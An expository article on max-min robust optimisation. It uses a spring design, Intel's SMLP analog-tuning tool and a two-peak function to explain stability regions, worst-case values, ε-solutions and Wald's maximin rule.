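# Max-min robust optimisation over a perturbation neighbourhood: worst-case value, stability regions and ε-solutions

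## Why the best configuration on paper can fail in use

Max-min robust optimisation is a method for choosing a system's settings when those settings will shift a little in use. Ordinary optimisation ranks each choice by its result when everything goes to plan. The max-min method ranks each choice by the worst result anywhere in a region around it, and takes the choice whose worst result is highest. It belongs to the wider field of robust optimisation, in which the analyst can put bounds on what may go wrong but often has no probabilities for it.

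### Configuration, objective and constraint

*Robust Optimization of Spring Design under Variable Manufacturing Tolerances* (Sroka and Wierzchoń, 2026) uses a standard test problem in which the designer of a coil spring chooses the wire diameter, x₁, the mean coil diameter, x₂, and the number of active coils, x₃. A set of chosen values is called a configuration, written x. The designer wants the lightest spring, and the mass is proportional to (x₃ + 2)x₂x₁². A function that scores every configuration is called the objective. Minimising the mass is the same as maximising its negative, so we can follow the convention that a higher objective is better.

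However light it is, the spring must also satisfy four constraints. It must deflect far enough under its load, keep the shear stress in the wire below a limit, have a high enough natural frequency and stay within a maximum overall diameter. The nominal optimum is the configuration with the best objective value among those that meet all four constraints, assuming every quantity takes exactly its planned value.

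Minimising the spring's weight uses up the slack in the deflection constraint that would have absorbed manufacturing errors. This constraint requires x₂³x₃ / (71785 x₁⁴) to be at least 1, where x₁ is the wire diameter, x₂ the coil diameter and x₃ the number of coils. Removing part of a coil saves material, and the test problem allows fractions of a coil. The stress and diameter constraints do not contain x₃, and fewer coils make the frequency constraint easier to meet. The lightest spring therefore meets the deflection constraint with nothing to spare, as long as it has more than the permitted minimum of two coils. If the wire comes out 2% too thick, which is the tolerance that Sroka and Wierzchoń adopt for dimensions, x₁⁴ rises by 8.2%, the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.92, and the spring no longer deflects as far as it must. If the coil also comes out 2% too narrow, the shortfall grows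 to 13%.

### Two ways for the plan to go wrong

A wire made thicker than specified is an implementation error, because the designer chose one x and the workshop produced another. Hughes, Goerigk and Wright (2018), in *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty*, define this as the case where a decision "cannot be put into practice with full accuracy". Causes include manufacturing tolerance, slow drift during the product's life, and rounding to the sizes that a supplier stocks. Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a cake recipe that professionals develop with accurate scales and a steady oven, and that amateurs then bake with rough tablespoons and ovens whose temperature drifts. The developers controlled the inputs exactly during their search, but the recipe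 should be judged by how the amateurs' cakes taste.

The other kind of failure comes from data uncertainty. The designer gets exactly the x they asked for, but the numbers in the problem were wrong. The constant 71785 in the spring's deflection constraint, for example, depends on the load and on the stiffness of the wire material. Sroka and Wierzchoń allow mechanical properties of the material to vary by 7%, far more than they allow for the dimensions.

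A structure optimised for one load can perform very badly under another, much smaller one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, describe a cantilever arm built of thin bars and optimised to be as stiff as possible under one planned force at its tip. They measured stiffness by compliance, the energy the arm stores under load, which is lower for a stiffer arm. Compliance was 1 under the planned force, but a different force a tenth as large raised it more than 3,000-fold. They then optimised the arm against both the planned force and any load up to a tenth of its size. The new arm's compliance was 1.0024 under the planned force, about a quarter of one percent worse, and at most 1.003 under the small loads. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) describes a more extreme case from the earlier literature, an elastic microstructure that is the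 best possible for one load but becomes the worst possible after an infinitesimal change in that load.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's explanation also applies to the spring. They argue that practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions, and that a solver using the planned data normally returns one on the edge of that set, where a slight change in the data can make the solution very bad. A robust method looks for a solution well inside the set.

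The same paper points out that for linear problems the two kinds of error are interchangeable. Suppose a cost contains the term c₁x₁ and the builder delivers 1.04x₁. The term then costs 1.04c₁x₁, the same as if the builder had delivered x₁ exactly and the price had been 1.04c₁. An error of up to 5% in each component of x is therefore equivalent to an error of up to 5% in the coefficients, and a method for uncertain data handles both. The conversion works less well when the objective is nonlinear in x. In the spring example, a 2% error in the wire diameter had the same effect as an 8% error in the constant. When the objective comes from a simulation or a neural network, there may be no coefficient to move the error to, and it is simpler to treat the error as a displacement of x.

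### Tuning analog parts at Intel

Intel meets both kinds of error when it tunes the transmitters and receivers that link a chip to a peripheral device. These parts are analog, meaning that they work with continuously varying signals rather than 0s and 1s. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) describes the software tool that Intel uses to tune them. The designer fixes some values, called knobs, before the device goes into operation, and the environment sets others, called inputs, while it runs. The objective measures signal quality, and a typical problem has between 5 and 20 knobs and inputs together. Temperature, electromagnetic interference, manufacturing variation and ageing all disturb the device after the designer has finished, and they matter more for analog parts than for others.

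*Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, reports an example of this problem. It studies six problems from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab, each with a neural network standing in for the device. For one of them, it examines the points close to configurations found by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses a statistical model of the objective to pick the next point to try. Some high-scoring configurations had near neighbours with very different scores, so an engineer who built one could lose the high score if the settings shifted slightly.

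The neural network introduces the other kind of error. It learns the device's behaviour from a limited number of measurements, and the 2024 paper notes that few of these usually lie near the configuration the search recommends. A peak in its predictions may therefore not exist in the device. To address this, the tool measures the device again around the recommended configuration, adds the new data and retrains the network. This corrects the predictions, but ageing and temperature still move the device away from the chosen configuration.

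### A short history

Rules that judge a decision by its worst outcome date from the 1940s and 1950s, above all from the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, but they took a long time to reach engineering calculation. In 1998, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that many analysts still put in planned values for uncertain data, solved the problem, and at best checked afterwards how the answer responded to tiny changes. The only direct forerunners they knew of in mathematical programming were a 1973 note by A. L. Soyster and two papers that followed it. Their work, along with that of Laurent El Ghaoui and others in the same decade, made the worst-case approach computable. They showed that for important classes of convex problems (those in which any local optimum is also the global one), efficient algorithms can also solve the worst-case version, provided the set of possible data has a suitable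 shape, such as an ellipsoid. Research on implementation errors in problems without that structure came later. *Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems* (Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo, 2010) starts from the observation that an optimised engineering design often turns out to be suboptimal once errors occur. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues still found only a few general search methods for such problems. The Intel work added formal proofs that a configuration is good throughout its region, and research continues with the cake-recipe paper of July 2026.

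### An example with two peaks

A function of a single setting is enough to show the whole difficulty. Let x run from 0 to 10, with no other constraint, and let the objective be

f(x) = max(10 − 10|x − 2|, 8 − |x − 7|).

Each of the two expressions describes a peak, and f takes whichever is higher. The peak at x = 2 reaches 10 but is narrow, and f drops by 10 for every unit of distance from it. The peak at x = 7 reaches only 8, but f drops by just 1 per unit. Between them f sinks to about 3.6, near x = 2.6. The nominal optimum is x = 2. Both peaks are symmetrical close to the top, so a shift to the left costs as much as a shift to the right:

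| Shift in either direction | f when the designer chose x = 2 | f when the designer chose x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

With a shift of 0.3, the configuration that scored 10 on paper scores 7, while the one that scored 8 scores 7.7. Their order reverses at a shift between 0.2 and 0.3.

The same table covers one kind of data uncertainty, an error in the position of the narrow peak. If the designer sets x = 2 exactly but the peak is really at 2.3, the result is again 7. The table does not cover an error in the peak's height. If the peak really reached only 7.5, x = 2 would be the wrong choice even with no shift, and checking points near x = 2 in the mistaken formula would not reveal this.

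This f was built to make the point, but the same pattern appears in a two-variable polynomial that Hughes and colleagues take from Bertsimas and colleagues' work. Here f is a cost, so lower is better. Each variable runs from −1 to 4, and errors can displace the configuration by up to 0.5. The nominal optimum, which is the best configuration without errors, is at (2.8, 4.0), with a cost of −20.8. The configuration with the lowest worst-case cost, roughly 4.3, is far away, at about (−0.18, 0.29). Since no configuration has a lower worst-case cost, there must be a point within 0.5 of the nominal optimum where the cost is at least about 4.3. The polynomial is also a test function. The Intel result is better evidence that the pattern occurs in practice, though it too concerns a model of a device.

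Choosing x = 7 gives up 2 points out of 10 if there is no perturbation. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's robust truss gave up almost nothing, and they thought robustness would often require little sacrifice. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* argues that worst-case methods are often too pessimistic and produce designs that perform poorly under normal conditions to guard against an unlikely event. Both views can be right, because the loss depends on whether there is a good configuration whose neighbours also perform well. In the example, the best such configuration reaches 8.

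The preference for x = 7 also depends on what counts as near, which the table leaves open. If shifts of 0.3 can happen, x = 7 is better, but if the equipment never strays by more than 0.1, x = 2 is better throughout. With several settings, one also has to say whether all of them can be off at once, and by how much each. The Intel data sets released as Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020), *benchmarks intel*, contain quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a timing setting that takes only whole numbers, and two columns of labels. A shift of 0.3 is meaningful for the rescaled quantities but not for the labels.

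The values of f across each region then have to be reduced to one score. One option is the worst value, which favours x = 7 (7.7) over x = 2 (7). But the average of f is higher between 1.7 and 2.3 than between 6.7 and 7.3, so a designer who will make thousands of units and cares about the typical one could reasonably stay with x = 2.

Last, a computer search seldom finds the exact best configuration. A search that stops at x = 6.96 has found a configuration whose worst value within 0.3 is 7.66, when 7.7 was possible. Whether to keep searching depends on how much more effort it would take and how much the missing 0.04 matters. The usual practice is to decide in advance how large a gap to accept, written ε. The 2022 experiments on Intel's devices used ε = 0.05.

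## The stability region and the worst-case value

The comparison between x = 2 and x = 7 depended on which points count as near. To rank every configuration by its worst result, a designer must first specify, for each x, the set of nearby points where the system might end up. This set is the stability region of x, and the relation θ(x, x′) holds when x′ is in it.

Brauße and colleagues give a general form of the problem in their 2022 paper and place only two conditions on θ. First, θ must be reflexive, meaning that θ(x, x) holds for every x. Each configuration then lies in its own region, as it should, since the system may end up exactly where the designer aimed. Reflexivity also ensures that no region is empty, and an empty region would have no worst value. Second, for practical reasons, θ must be a formula that a solver can check for any given pair of points. It need not be symmetric or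 come from a distance.

### Balls, boxes and percentages

The most common region is a ball, where θ(x, x′) holds when ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r. Here r is the radius and ‖·‖ is a norm, which measures the size of a difference. With a single setting, the ball is the interval from x − r to x + r. With several settings, its shape depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm is straight-line distance and gives a disc in two dimensions. The Chebyshev norm is the largest difference in any one setting and gives a box, in which every setting can be off by up to r regardless of the others. Brauße and colleagues use the Chebyshev norm, which suits tolerances that engineers state part by part. A box is also simple for the solver to handle because it is a list of intervals.

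The two shapes differ more as the number of settings grows. Suppose f falls by 1 for every unit of error in each of 20 settings, and r = 0.3. At the worst corner of the box, all 20 settings are off by 0.3 and f falls by 6. The Euclidean ball also allows any one setting to be off by 0.3, but if all 20 are off equally, each can be off by only about 0.067. The most f can fall is then about 1.34. The choice of norm therefore depends on whether all the errors could reach their limits together. Hughes and colleagues mention a compromise from the literature, which allows errors in only some of the settings at a time. If at most 5 of the 20 settings can be off by 0.3, f falls by at most 1.5.

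Many tolerances are percentages, which give the region a relative radius that grows with the magnitude of the value at its centre. With a tolerance of 10%, θ(x, x′) holds when |x − x′| ≤ 0.1|x|. The Intel problems in the 2022 experiments needed regions of this kind. The relation is not symmetric. For example, 9 is in the region of 10, which runs from 9 to 11, but 10 is not in the region of 9, which runs from 8.1 to 9.9.

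This matters when a search finds a bad point. If f is too low at 9, the search must rule out every configuration whose region contains 9, which means those from about 8.18 to 10. Ruling out the region of 9 instead would wrongly keep the configurations between 9.9 and 10, which can drift to 9, and wrongly discard those between 8.1 and 8.18, which cannot.

A relative radius also depends on where the scale starts. A temperature of 20 °C with a 10% tolerance can drift by up to 2 degrees, but the same temperature written as 293 kelvin can drift by up to 29. A setting of exactly 0 has a radius of 0, so the model treats it as perfectly accurate. With several settings, the designer must also say what the percentage refers to. The 2022 paper gives the example of a radius relative to ‖x‖, the size of the whole configuration, while SMLP, the tool that Intel uses, lets the user give each setting its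 own relative radius. For the configuration (10, 1) with a 10% tolerance, the Chebyshev norm is 10, so a radius relative to ‖x‖ lets both settings move by up to 1, and the second can be anywhere from 0 to 2. With a separate percentage for each setting, the second stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

In the two-peak example, a relative radius can change which peak is the better choice. With a tolerance of 10%, x = 2 can drift by 0.2 and x = 7 by 0.7. The lowest value of f is then 8 near x = 2 and 7.3 near x = 7, so the narrow peak is better.

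### Whole numbers and categories

Choosing a radius takes more care when a setting cannot vary smoothly. SMLP accepts real numbers, whole numbers and items from a finite list. In the tool's manual, Brauße and colleagues describe a specification with a whole-number knob that runs from 3 to 7 and has a radius of 0.2. If the perturbed value must also be a whole number, no other value lies within 0.2 of the chosen one, so the knob is exact in the model. This is reasonable for the number of screws in a bracket, but a switch that can slip by one notch needs a radius of 1.

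Constraints on the values a designer can choose need not apply to the perturbed values. A workshop may stock wire in only three diameters, but the actual diameter of a wire can be anywhere within the tolerance of its nominal diameter. SMLP's formula allows for this by applying the constraint η to the chosen x but not to the perturbed x′.

Categories are harder to handle because they have no natural distance. By default, SMLP replaces each category with a whole number. If three materials become 1, 2 and 3, a radius of 1 makes material 2 near both of the others but keeps materials 1 and 3 apart, only because of the order in which they were listed. An alternative is the Hamming distance, which counts the settings in which two configurations differ. *Position Paper* (2026), which is about whether decision software's answers survive small changes, describes it as a natural choice for binary or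 whole-number decisions. A Hamming radius of 1 lets any one setting take any other value, which would suit a process that occasionally fits one wrong part. A relation can also mix these rules, for example by counting x′ as near x when every numerical setting is within 0.3 and every category is the same.

Some useful regions are not based on closeness in the usual sense. In *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018) sorted 1,682 films into 80 groups and looked for the group to recommend to a given user, judging each group by the film in it that the user would like least. They set the distance between two films to 0 if both are in the same group and to 1 otherwise, and set the radius, which they write as ε, to 0. Each film's region is then its whole group, so choosing a film amounts to choosing a group.

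### The edge of the domain

Part of a region may fall outside X, the set of legal configurations. Take the objective g(x) = x on X = [0, 10], with r = 0.3. Researchers use several conventions for the points beyond the edge, and these can lead to different answers:

| Convention | Perturbed points that count | Best x | Worst value of g there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the region | Only those inside X | 10 | 9.7 |
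| Require the whole region to be legal | All, and all must be inside X | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| Extend the objective beyond X | All, inside X or not | 10 | 9.7 |

Both Brauße et al. and Bogunovic et al. clip the region. Clipping assumes that no perturbation can carry the system past the edge, as with a dial that has a mechanical stop. Requiring the whole region to be legal assumes that a perturbation can cross the edge and that the designer cannot accept this. Hughes et al. note that shrinking X by r on every side enforces this requirement. By default, they extend the objective instead, which assumes that the limit applies only to the designer's choice and that f is still correct beyond it. In the table, extending gives the same answer as clipping, but only because g keeps rising past 10. If the machine jammed at any setting above 10 and g dropped to 0 there, extending would give x = 9.7. Extending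 is risky when f is a neural network, because the network returns a value for points outside X even if no measurement supports it.

Clipping favours configurations at the edge of X because their regions are smaller and so contain fewer neighbours that could be bad. With 20 settings, the region of a configuration in a corner of X contains only half of each interval, which leaves about a millionth of the box's volume.

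The convention can make a large difference. Bogunovic and colleagues tested their method on the polynomial from Bertsimas and colleagues' work, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They report a worst value of −22.34 for the nominal optimum, but their domain stops at 3.2 in the first variable and they clip the region to it. The point (3.32, 4.0) is outside the domain but within the permitted error of 0.5, and the polynomial there is about −34. The best robust configuration has a worst value of −4.33, and its whole region lies inside the domain, so clipping does not affect it. It beats the nominal optimum under either convention, but clipping understates the margin by more than a quarter.

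### The worst-case value

Once the designer has fixed the region, the worst-case value of a configuration is the lowest value that f takes in it:

V(x) = min { f(x′) : x′ in X and θ(x, x′) }.

The max-min problem is to find the x in X with the highest V(x), and y* is that highest value. Brauße and colleagues define the problem this way, assuming that f is continuous and X is compact, which for sets of real-valued settings means closed and bounded.

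With a single setting, V can be drawn by sliding a window of width 2r along the graph of f and plotting the lowest value inside the window at each position. *Automatic Generation of Algorithms for Black-Box Robust Optimisation Problems* (Hughes, Goerigk and Dokka, 2020) does the equivalent for a cost function on [0, 10] with a radius of 0.5, plotting the highest value in each window because the aim is to keep costs low. The new curve reaches its minimum at a different point from the original function.

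The two assumptions are there because a function does not always reach a highest or lowest value. For example, over the points less than 0.3 away from 5, the function g(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 4.7 but never equals it. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), who study problems in which one party decides after another, allow for such cases by defining the worst case as a bound that the function need not reach.

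A continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its lowest value. If the region is a closed ball, the part of it inside X is compact, and it is nonempty because it contains x. The lowest value V(x) therefore exists for every x.

The highest V exists too if V is itself continuous. An argument that Lewis and Pang (2008), in *Lipschitz behavior of the robust regularization*, use for worst-case costs shows when this is so. Write V(x; r) for the worst-case value with radius r, and take another configuration w at a distance d from x, with d less than r. The ball of radius r − d around x lies inside the ball of radius r around w, which in turn lies inside the ball of radius r + d around x. The minimum over a larger set can only be lower or the same, so

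V(x; r + d) ≤ V(w; r) ≤ V(x; r − d).

As w approaches x, d goes to 0. If V is continuous in the radius, both outer terms converge to V(x; r), so V(w; r) does too. V is then continuous on the compact set X and attains its maximum there.

The condition on the radius holds when X is an interval, a box or any other convex set, but it can fail if X has gaps. Let X consist of the two intervals [0, 1] and [1.3, 2], let f(x) = x on the first and f(x) = −5 on the second, and let r = 0.3. For x just below 1, the region stays within the first interval, and V(x) = x − 0.3, which approaches 0.7 as x approaches 1. At x = 1 the region reaches 1.3, and V drops to −5. No configuration achieves 0.7, although some come arbitrarily close. A designer can still look for an ε-solution, whose worst-case value is within a chosen ε > 0 of the supremum.

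### Constraints and free inputs

Most designs also have constraints, and a robust design must satisfy them throughout its region. The spring's deflection ratio, for example, can fall by 13% when the wire and coil diameters are each off by 2%, so its nominal value must be at least 1.15. The ratio is proportional to the number of coils, so a designer who keeps the same diameters needs 15% more coils than in the nominal optimum.

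A knob stays close to its chosen value, but the environment can set a free input, such as temperature, to any legal value while the system runs. A free input therefore has no centre or radius. The worst-case value is the lowest f over every x′ in the region and every legal value of the free inputs.

Brauße and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on SMLP, put all of this into one logical formula. They write p for the knobs and x for the inputs. With x for the configuration, as before, and u for the inputs, a value z is achievable if

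∃x [ η(x) ∧ ∀x′ ∀u ( θ(x, x′) ∧ α(x′, u) → β(x′, u) ∧ f(x′, u) ≥ z ) ].

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". In words, there is a configuration x that the designer is allowed to choose and that passes the following test. For every x′ near x and every input u, if x′ and u satisfy the assumptions α, then the requirements β hold and the objective is at least z. The highest z for which the formula is true is y*. (The original formula also has variables for the system's outputs and a clause that ties them to the neural network or other model.)

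The guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy the assumptions α. In an example from the 2024 paper, α is the condition that the first input is greater than the sum of the other two, β is the condition that the output is more than twice the first input, and the radius is 0.5. The configuration that SMLP finds will meet β whenever the first input is greater than that sum, but the guarantee doesn't restrict the output for other inputs.

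How the edge of the domain is handled depends on whether the limit is part of α or β. If x′ ≤ 10 is part of α, points beyond 10 are ignored and the region is clipped there. If it is part of β, a point beyond 10 violates a requirement, so with r = 0.3 every configuration above 9.7 fails. SMLP treats the declared range of a knob as an assumption, so it clips by default. A user who wants the whole region to stay within the real limit has to declare a wider range and add that limit to β.

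An example from the manual shows how much the range of the inputs matters. It has one knob x between −2 and 2, one input u between −1 and 1, and an output that must not exceed 0. The output is u if u is positive, x if only x is positive, and 0 otherwise. No value of x meets the requirement, because u can be positive. If u can only lie between −1 and 0, any x from −2 to 0 meets the requirement for every radius up to |x|, which is 0 at x = 0. A method that ignored perturbations could return x = 0, where any upward drift of the knob would break the requirement.

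At the other end of the range, clipping lets the setting x = −2 tolerate a radius of 2, even though half of the interval from −4 to 0 lies outside the knob's range. If the whole region had to lie within that range, the largest possible radius would be 1, at x = −1.

Bogunovic and colleagues show that a free input can also be treated as part of the region. They combine x and u into one point and define the distance between two such points as the difference in x alone. With a radius of 0, x stays as chosen and u can be anything. The definition of V for regions therefore covers free inputs without change.

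### How V relates to f

Every configuration lies in its own region, so V(x) is never higher than f(x), and therefore y* is never higher than the nominal maximum. As r grows, V(x) falls or stays the same, because the larger region contains all the points of the smaller one.

How far V can fall depends on how steep f is. Suppose that f has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving x by a distance d changes f by at most L·d. Then f is at least f(x) − L·r everywhere within r of x. Applied to the nominal optimum, written x₀, this gives

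f(x₀) − L·r ≤ V(x₀) ≤ y* ≤ f(x₀).

The nominal optimum therefore loses at most L·r under perturbation, and its worst-case value is within L·r of the best worst-case value of any configuration. If L·r is smaller than the gap ε the designer will accept, the designer can use the nominal optimum without a robust search. It also follows that y* approaches the nominal maximum as r shrinks. Brauße and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the size of the region and closeness to the best single point.

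For the two-peak function, L is 10, the steepness of the narrow peak's sides. With r = 0.3, the nominal optimum can lose at most L·r = 3, and it loses exactly that, falling from 10 to 7. This worst-case value of 7 is only 0.7 below the best possible one, 7.7, so L·r overestimates that gap. L must be calculated in the same norm as the region. In the example with 20 settings, L is 20 for the Chebyshev norm and √20 for the Euclidean norm, which gives losses of 6 and 1.34 when r = 0.3.

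V is often smoother than f. Lewis and Pang prove that if f is continuous and finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe its graph, then V has a finite Lipschitz constant around any given point when r is positive and small enough, even if f does not. One of their examples is a cost equal to −x for negative x and √x otherwise. This cost is lowest at 0, but its slope grows without bound as x approaches 0 from the right. With r = 0.3, choosing x = 0 risks a cost of √0.3, about 0.55. The robust optimum is further from the steep side, at about −0.12, where the cost is about 0.42 at both ends of the region. Both peaks in the running example are symmetrical near the top, so their best configurations stay at x = 2 and x = 7.

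### Where the best configuration changes

In the two-peak example, the worst point in the region of either peak is at its ends. The worst-case value is 10 − 10r at x = 2, for radii up to about 0.78, and 8 − r at x = 7. Any other configuration on the same slope has one end of its region further down, so the choice is between the two peaks. They are equally good when

10 − 10r = 8 − r, which gives r = 2/9, or about 0.22.

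Below a radius of 2/9 the best configuration is x = 2, and above it the best is x = 7. At 2/9 both have a worst-case value of about 7.78, so y* does not jump even though the best configuration changes by 5 units. The value y* falls by 10 per unit of radius before the switch and by 1 per unit afterwards.

An engineer who is unsure whether the tolerance is 0.21 or 0.23 must therefore choose between two very different designs. Choosing the wrong one lowers the worst-case value by only 0.11 if the true tolerance is 0.21, and by 0.07 if it is 0.23. With no perturbation, however, x = 2 gives 10 and x = 7 gives 8. When worst-case values are this close, it makes sense to use the nominal value as a tie-breaker. A larger error in r is more serious. For example, if the true tolerance is 0.5, choosing x = 2 lowers the worst-case value by 2.5.

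With r = 0.3, choosing x = 7 instead of x = 2 lowers the nominal value from 10 to 8 and raises the worst-case value from 7 to 7.7. The "price of robustness" usually means what the designer gives up in return for protection, though authors measure it differently. Hughes and colleagues define it as the nominal optimum minus the robust optimum, which here is 10 − 7.7 = 2.3. This figure includes the 2 points given up by moving to the lower peak and the 0.3 that the design at x = 7 can still lose. It does not include the worst-case loss at x = 2.

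The loss in nominal value is much larger for the polynomial, which falls from 20.8 at the nominal optimum to about 0.8 at the best robust configuration. The worst-case value rises by 18 with Bogunovic and colleagues' clipped regions, and by about 30 if perturbations can cross the edge of the domain. Neither the loss nor the gain reflects how likely the bad perturbations are, which would require an average over the region.

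### Who moves first

"Max" comes before "min" in the problem because the designer chooses x before the perturbation occurs. Som and colleagues treat robust optimisation as an example of a two-level problem, a type that goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg's work on markets in the 1930s. In such a problem, a leader decides first, a follower responds, and a cautious leader prepares for the most harmful response. Here the designer is the leader. Preparing for the worst perturbation leads to the same calculation as preparing for an opponent who can see x, even though the perturbation has no intentions.

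Reversing the order can only help the designer. Write the perturbed point as x + δ, with the same set of possible δ for every x. Then

max over x of min over δ of f(x + δ) ≤ min over δ of max over x of f(x + δ).

To see why, note that for any configuration x₁ and perturbation δ₁, the worst value for x₁ is at most f(x₁ + δ₁), which is at most the best value that any configuration can reach under δ₁. Since this holds for every x₁ and δ₁, it holds for the best x₁ and the worst δ₁. With a relative radius, the possible shifts depend on x, but writing the perturbed point as x(1 + δ) again gives every x the same set of δ.

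In the two-peak example with r = 0.3, the left side is 7.7 and the right side is 10. A designer who knows δ before choosing can set x = 2 − δ, which puts the system at the top of the narrow peak whatever δ is. The difference of 2.3 is the value of knowing the perturbation in advance. It equals Hughes and colleagues' price of robustness, because a designer who can cancel every shift always gets the nominal maximum.

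The equipment determines which order applies. Intel's knobs stay fixed during operation, so the max-min value applies to them. A machine that can measure its drift and correct for it falls between the two orders. If its sensor measures δ to within 0.1, the machine can aim for the narrow peak and miss by at most 0.1, which guarantees a value of 9.

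## Wald's maximin rule and the neighbourhood version

In the max-min problem the designer picks a configuration and the perturbation follows. Abraham Wald's maximin rule has the same order of moves but applies to any decision under uncertainty. It needs a set X of decisions, a set S of states, exactly one of which is true, and a payoff p(x, s) for each decision in each state. The decision-maker finds the lowest payoff of each decision, known as its security level, and takes the decision whose security level is highest:

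z* = max over x in X of min over s in S of p(x, s).

Here are the two peaks of the running example as decisions, with three possible shifts as states:

| | Shift of −0.3 | No shift | Shift of +0.3 | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| x = 7 | 7.7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The rule selects x = 7. It would do so even if x = 2 scored 1,000 without a shift, because only the lowest entry in each row counts.

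Sniedovich's tutorial on the rule, *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, adds conditions on what the states mean. The decision-maker must act before learning the state and knows only that it belongs to S, not whether some states are more likely than others. The formula can also describe problems without any uncertainty. In 1857 the mathematician J. J. Sylvester asked for the smallest circle containing a given set of points, which means finding the centre that minimises the distance to the farthest point. Manufacturing thousands of units is an intermediate case, because nearly every shift will occur in some unit. V(x) then describes the worst unit in the batch, whereas for a single device it describes the worst that might happen.

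### Wald's own problem

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers an experimenter who must act on data without knowing which probability distribution produced them. The states are the distributions that could have produced the data. The decisions are plans, which Wald calls decision functions, that specify which observations to make, when to stop, and what to do after every possible result. Instead of a payoff he uses risk, the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. His minimax solution is the plan that minimises the highest risk across the states, which is the maximin rule with risk treated as a negative payoff.

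Risk is the loss averaged over chance variation in the data, using the probabilities that each distribution supplies. Wald took the worst case only over the distribution itself, for which he had no probabilities.

One of his examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of goods in which an unknown proportion p is defective. The loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance of p from a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the loss is 100 times the distance. The largest loss is then 90 from accepting the lot, if every unit is defective, and 10 from rejecting it, if none is. A buyer who cannot inspect and must settle on one action should reject, which limits the loss to 10. Wald also allows randomised decisions, in which the experimenter sets the probability of each action. If the buyer accepts with probability 0.1, the expected loss is at most 9, whatever p is. If the buyer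 instead inspects one unit, rejects the lot when that unit is defective and accepts with probability 0.33 when it is sound, the highest expected loss falls to about 6.7, before the cost of the inspection.

Wald dated the basic ideas to a 1939 paper. *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945) extended them and connected them with John von Neumann's theory of games. His 1950 book allowed experiments in any number of stages. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, scholars disagree about how much the principle owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper.

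Wald gave little argument for the rule. He wrote that a minimax solution seems in general to be "a reasonable solution of the decision ..." when the experimenter has no probabilities for the states. He also valued the rule as a tool for proving other results, such as that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is the best choice on average for the probabilities least favourable to the experimenter. For the buyer without an inspection, these are 0.1 for a wholly defective lot and 0.9 for a perfect one. Accepting and rejecting then both cost 9 on average.

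### When a coin toss helps

Randomising can raise a guarantee a great deal. Suppose that a machine may drift left or right, and that two configurations score as follows:

| | Drift to the left | Drift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 0 | 2 |
| Configuration B | 2 | 0 |

Choosing either one outright guarantees only 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 1 on average under either drift. No other odds give a higher guaranteed average, because choosing A with probability q gives an average of 2(1 − q) if the machine drifts left and 2q if it drifts right, and the smaller of these is highest at q = 1/2.

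An opponent who knows the odds of the coin toss but not its result cannot push the average payoff below 1, but one who sees the result can answer A with a drift to the left and B with a drift to the right, making the payoff 0 every time. In von Neumann's games, which Wald used as his model, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, so the toss raises the guaranteed average payoff. In Sniedovich's account, the toss does not raise the guarantee, because the decision-maker moves first and Nature, an imaginary player who represents the uncertainty, answers with the worst state for that decision.

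The guarantee of 1 also holds only on average. Each device still scores 0 or 2, and a bound for a finished device must hold for whichever configuration the coin selected. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, concentrates on high-stakes uses where randomising is impossible or unwelcome, and engineering design is usually one of them.

Randomising would not help in the two-peak example. If an opponent tosses a coin to choose between shifts of −0.3 and +0.3, the average of f over the two shifts is at most 7 for any x near the narrow peak and at most 7.7 for any x at all. No mixture of configurations can therefore guarantee more than 7.7, which the designer can already guarantee by choosing x = 7.

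### The neighbourhood problem as a Wald game

The neighbourhood problem becomes Wald's if the states are the shifts u with |u| ≤ r and the payoff is f(x + u). The security level of x is then the lowest value of f(x + u) over these shifts, which is V(x), so z* equals y*.

Near the edge of the domain, the possible states depend on the decision. With r = 0.3 and clipped regions, for example, x = 9.9 can shift by −0.3 but not by +0.3. Sniedovich allows each decision its own state set S(x), which works because Nature moves second. The states can then be the perturbed points x′ themselves, with S(x) as the stability region of x and f(x′) as the payoff. This version also covers percentage tolerances and categories. Alternatively, the designer can keep one set of shifts for every x and enter f(x) as the payoff wherever a shift would leave the domain. This doesn't change the minimum, because each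 configuration lies in its own region and f(x) is therefore already among the values there.

The neighbourhood version differs from Wald's rule in practice because its states are only those near the choice. Wald's experimenter considers every distribution that could be true, whereas the designer at x = 7 with r = 0.3 considers only the points from 6.7 to 7.3 and ignores the valley at 2.6.

The rule cannot rank configurations if the perturbation can reach the whole domain. With r = 10, every region is the whole interval from 0 to 10, where the lowest value of f is 1, at x = 0, so every configuration scores 1. A max-min search is useful only when the designer's choice limits where the system can go.

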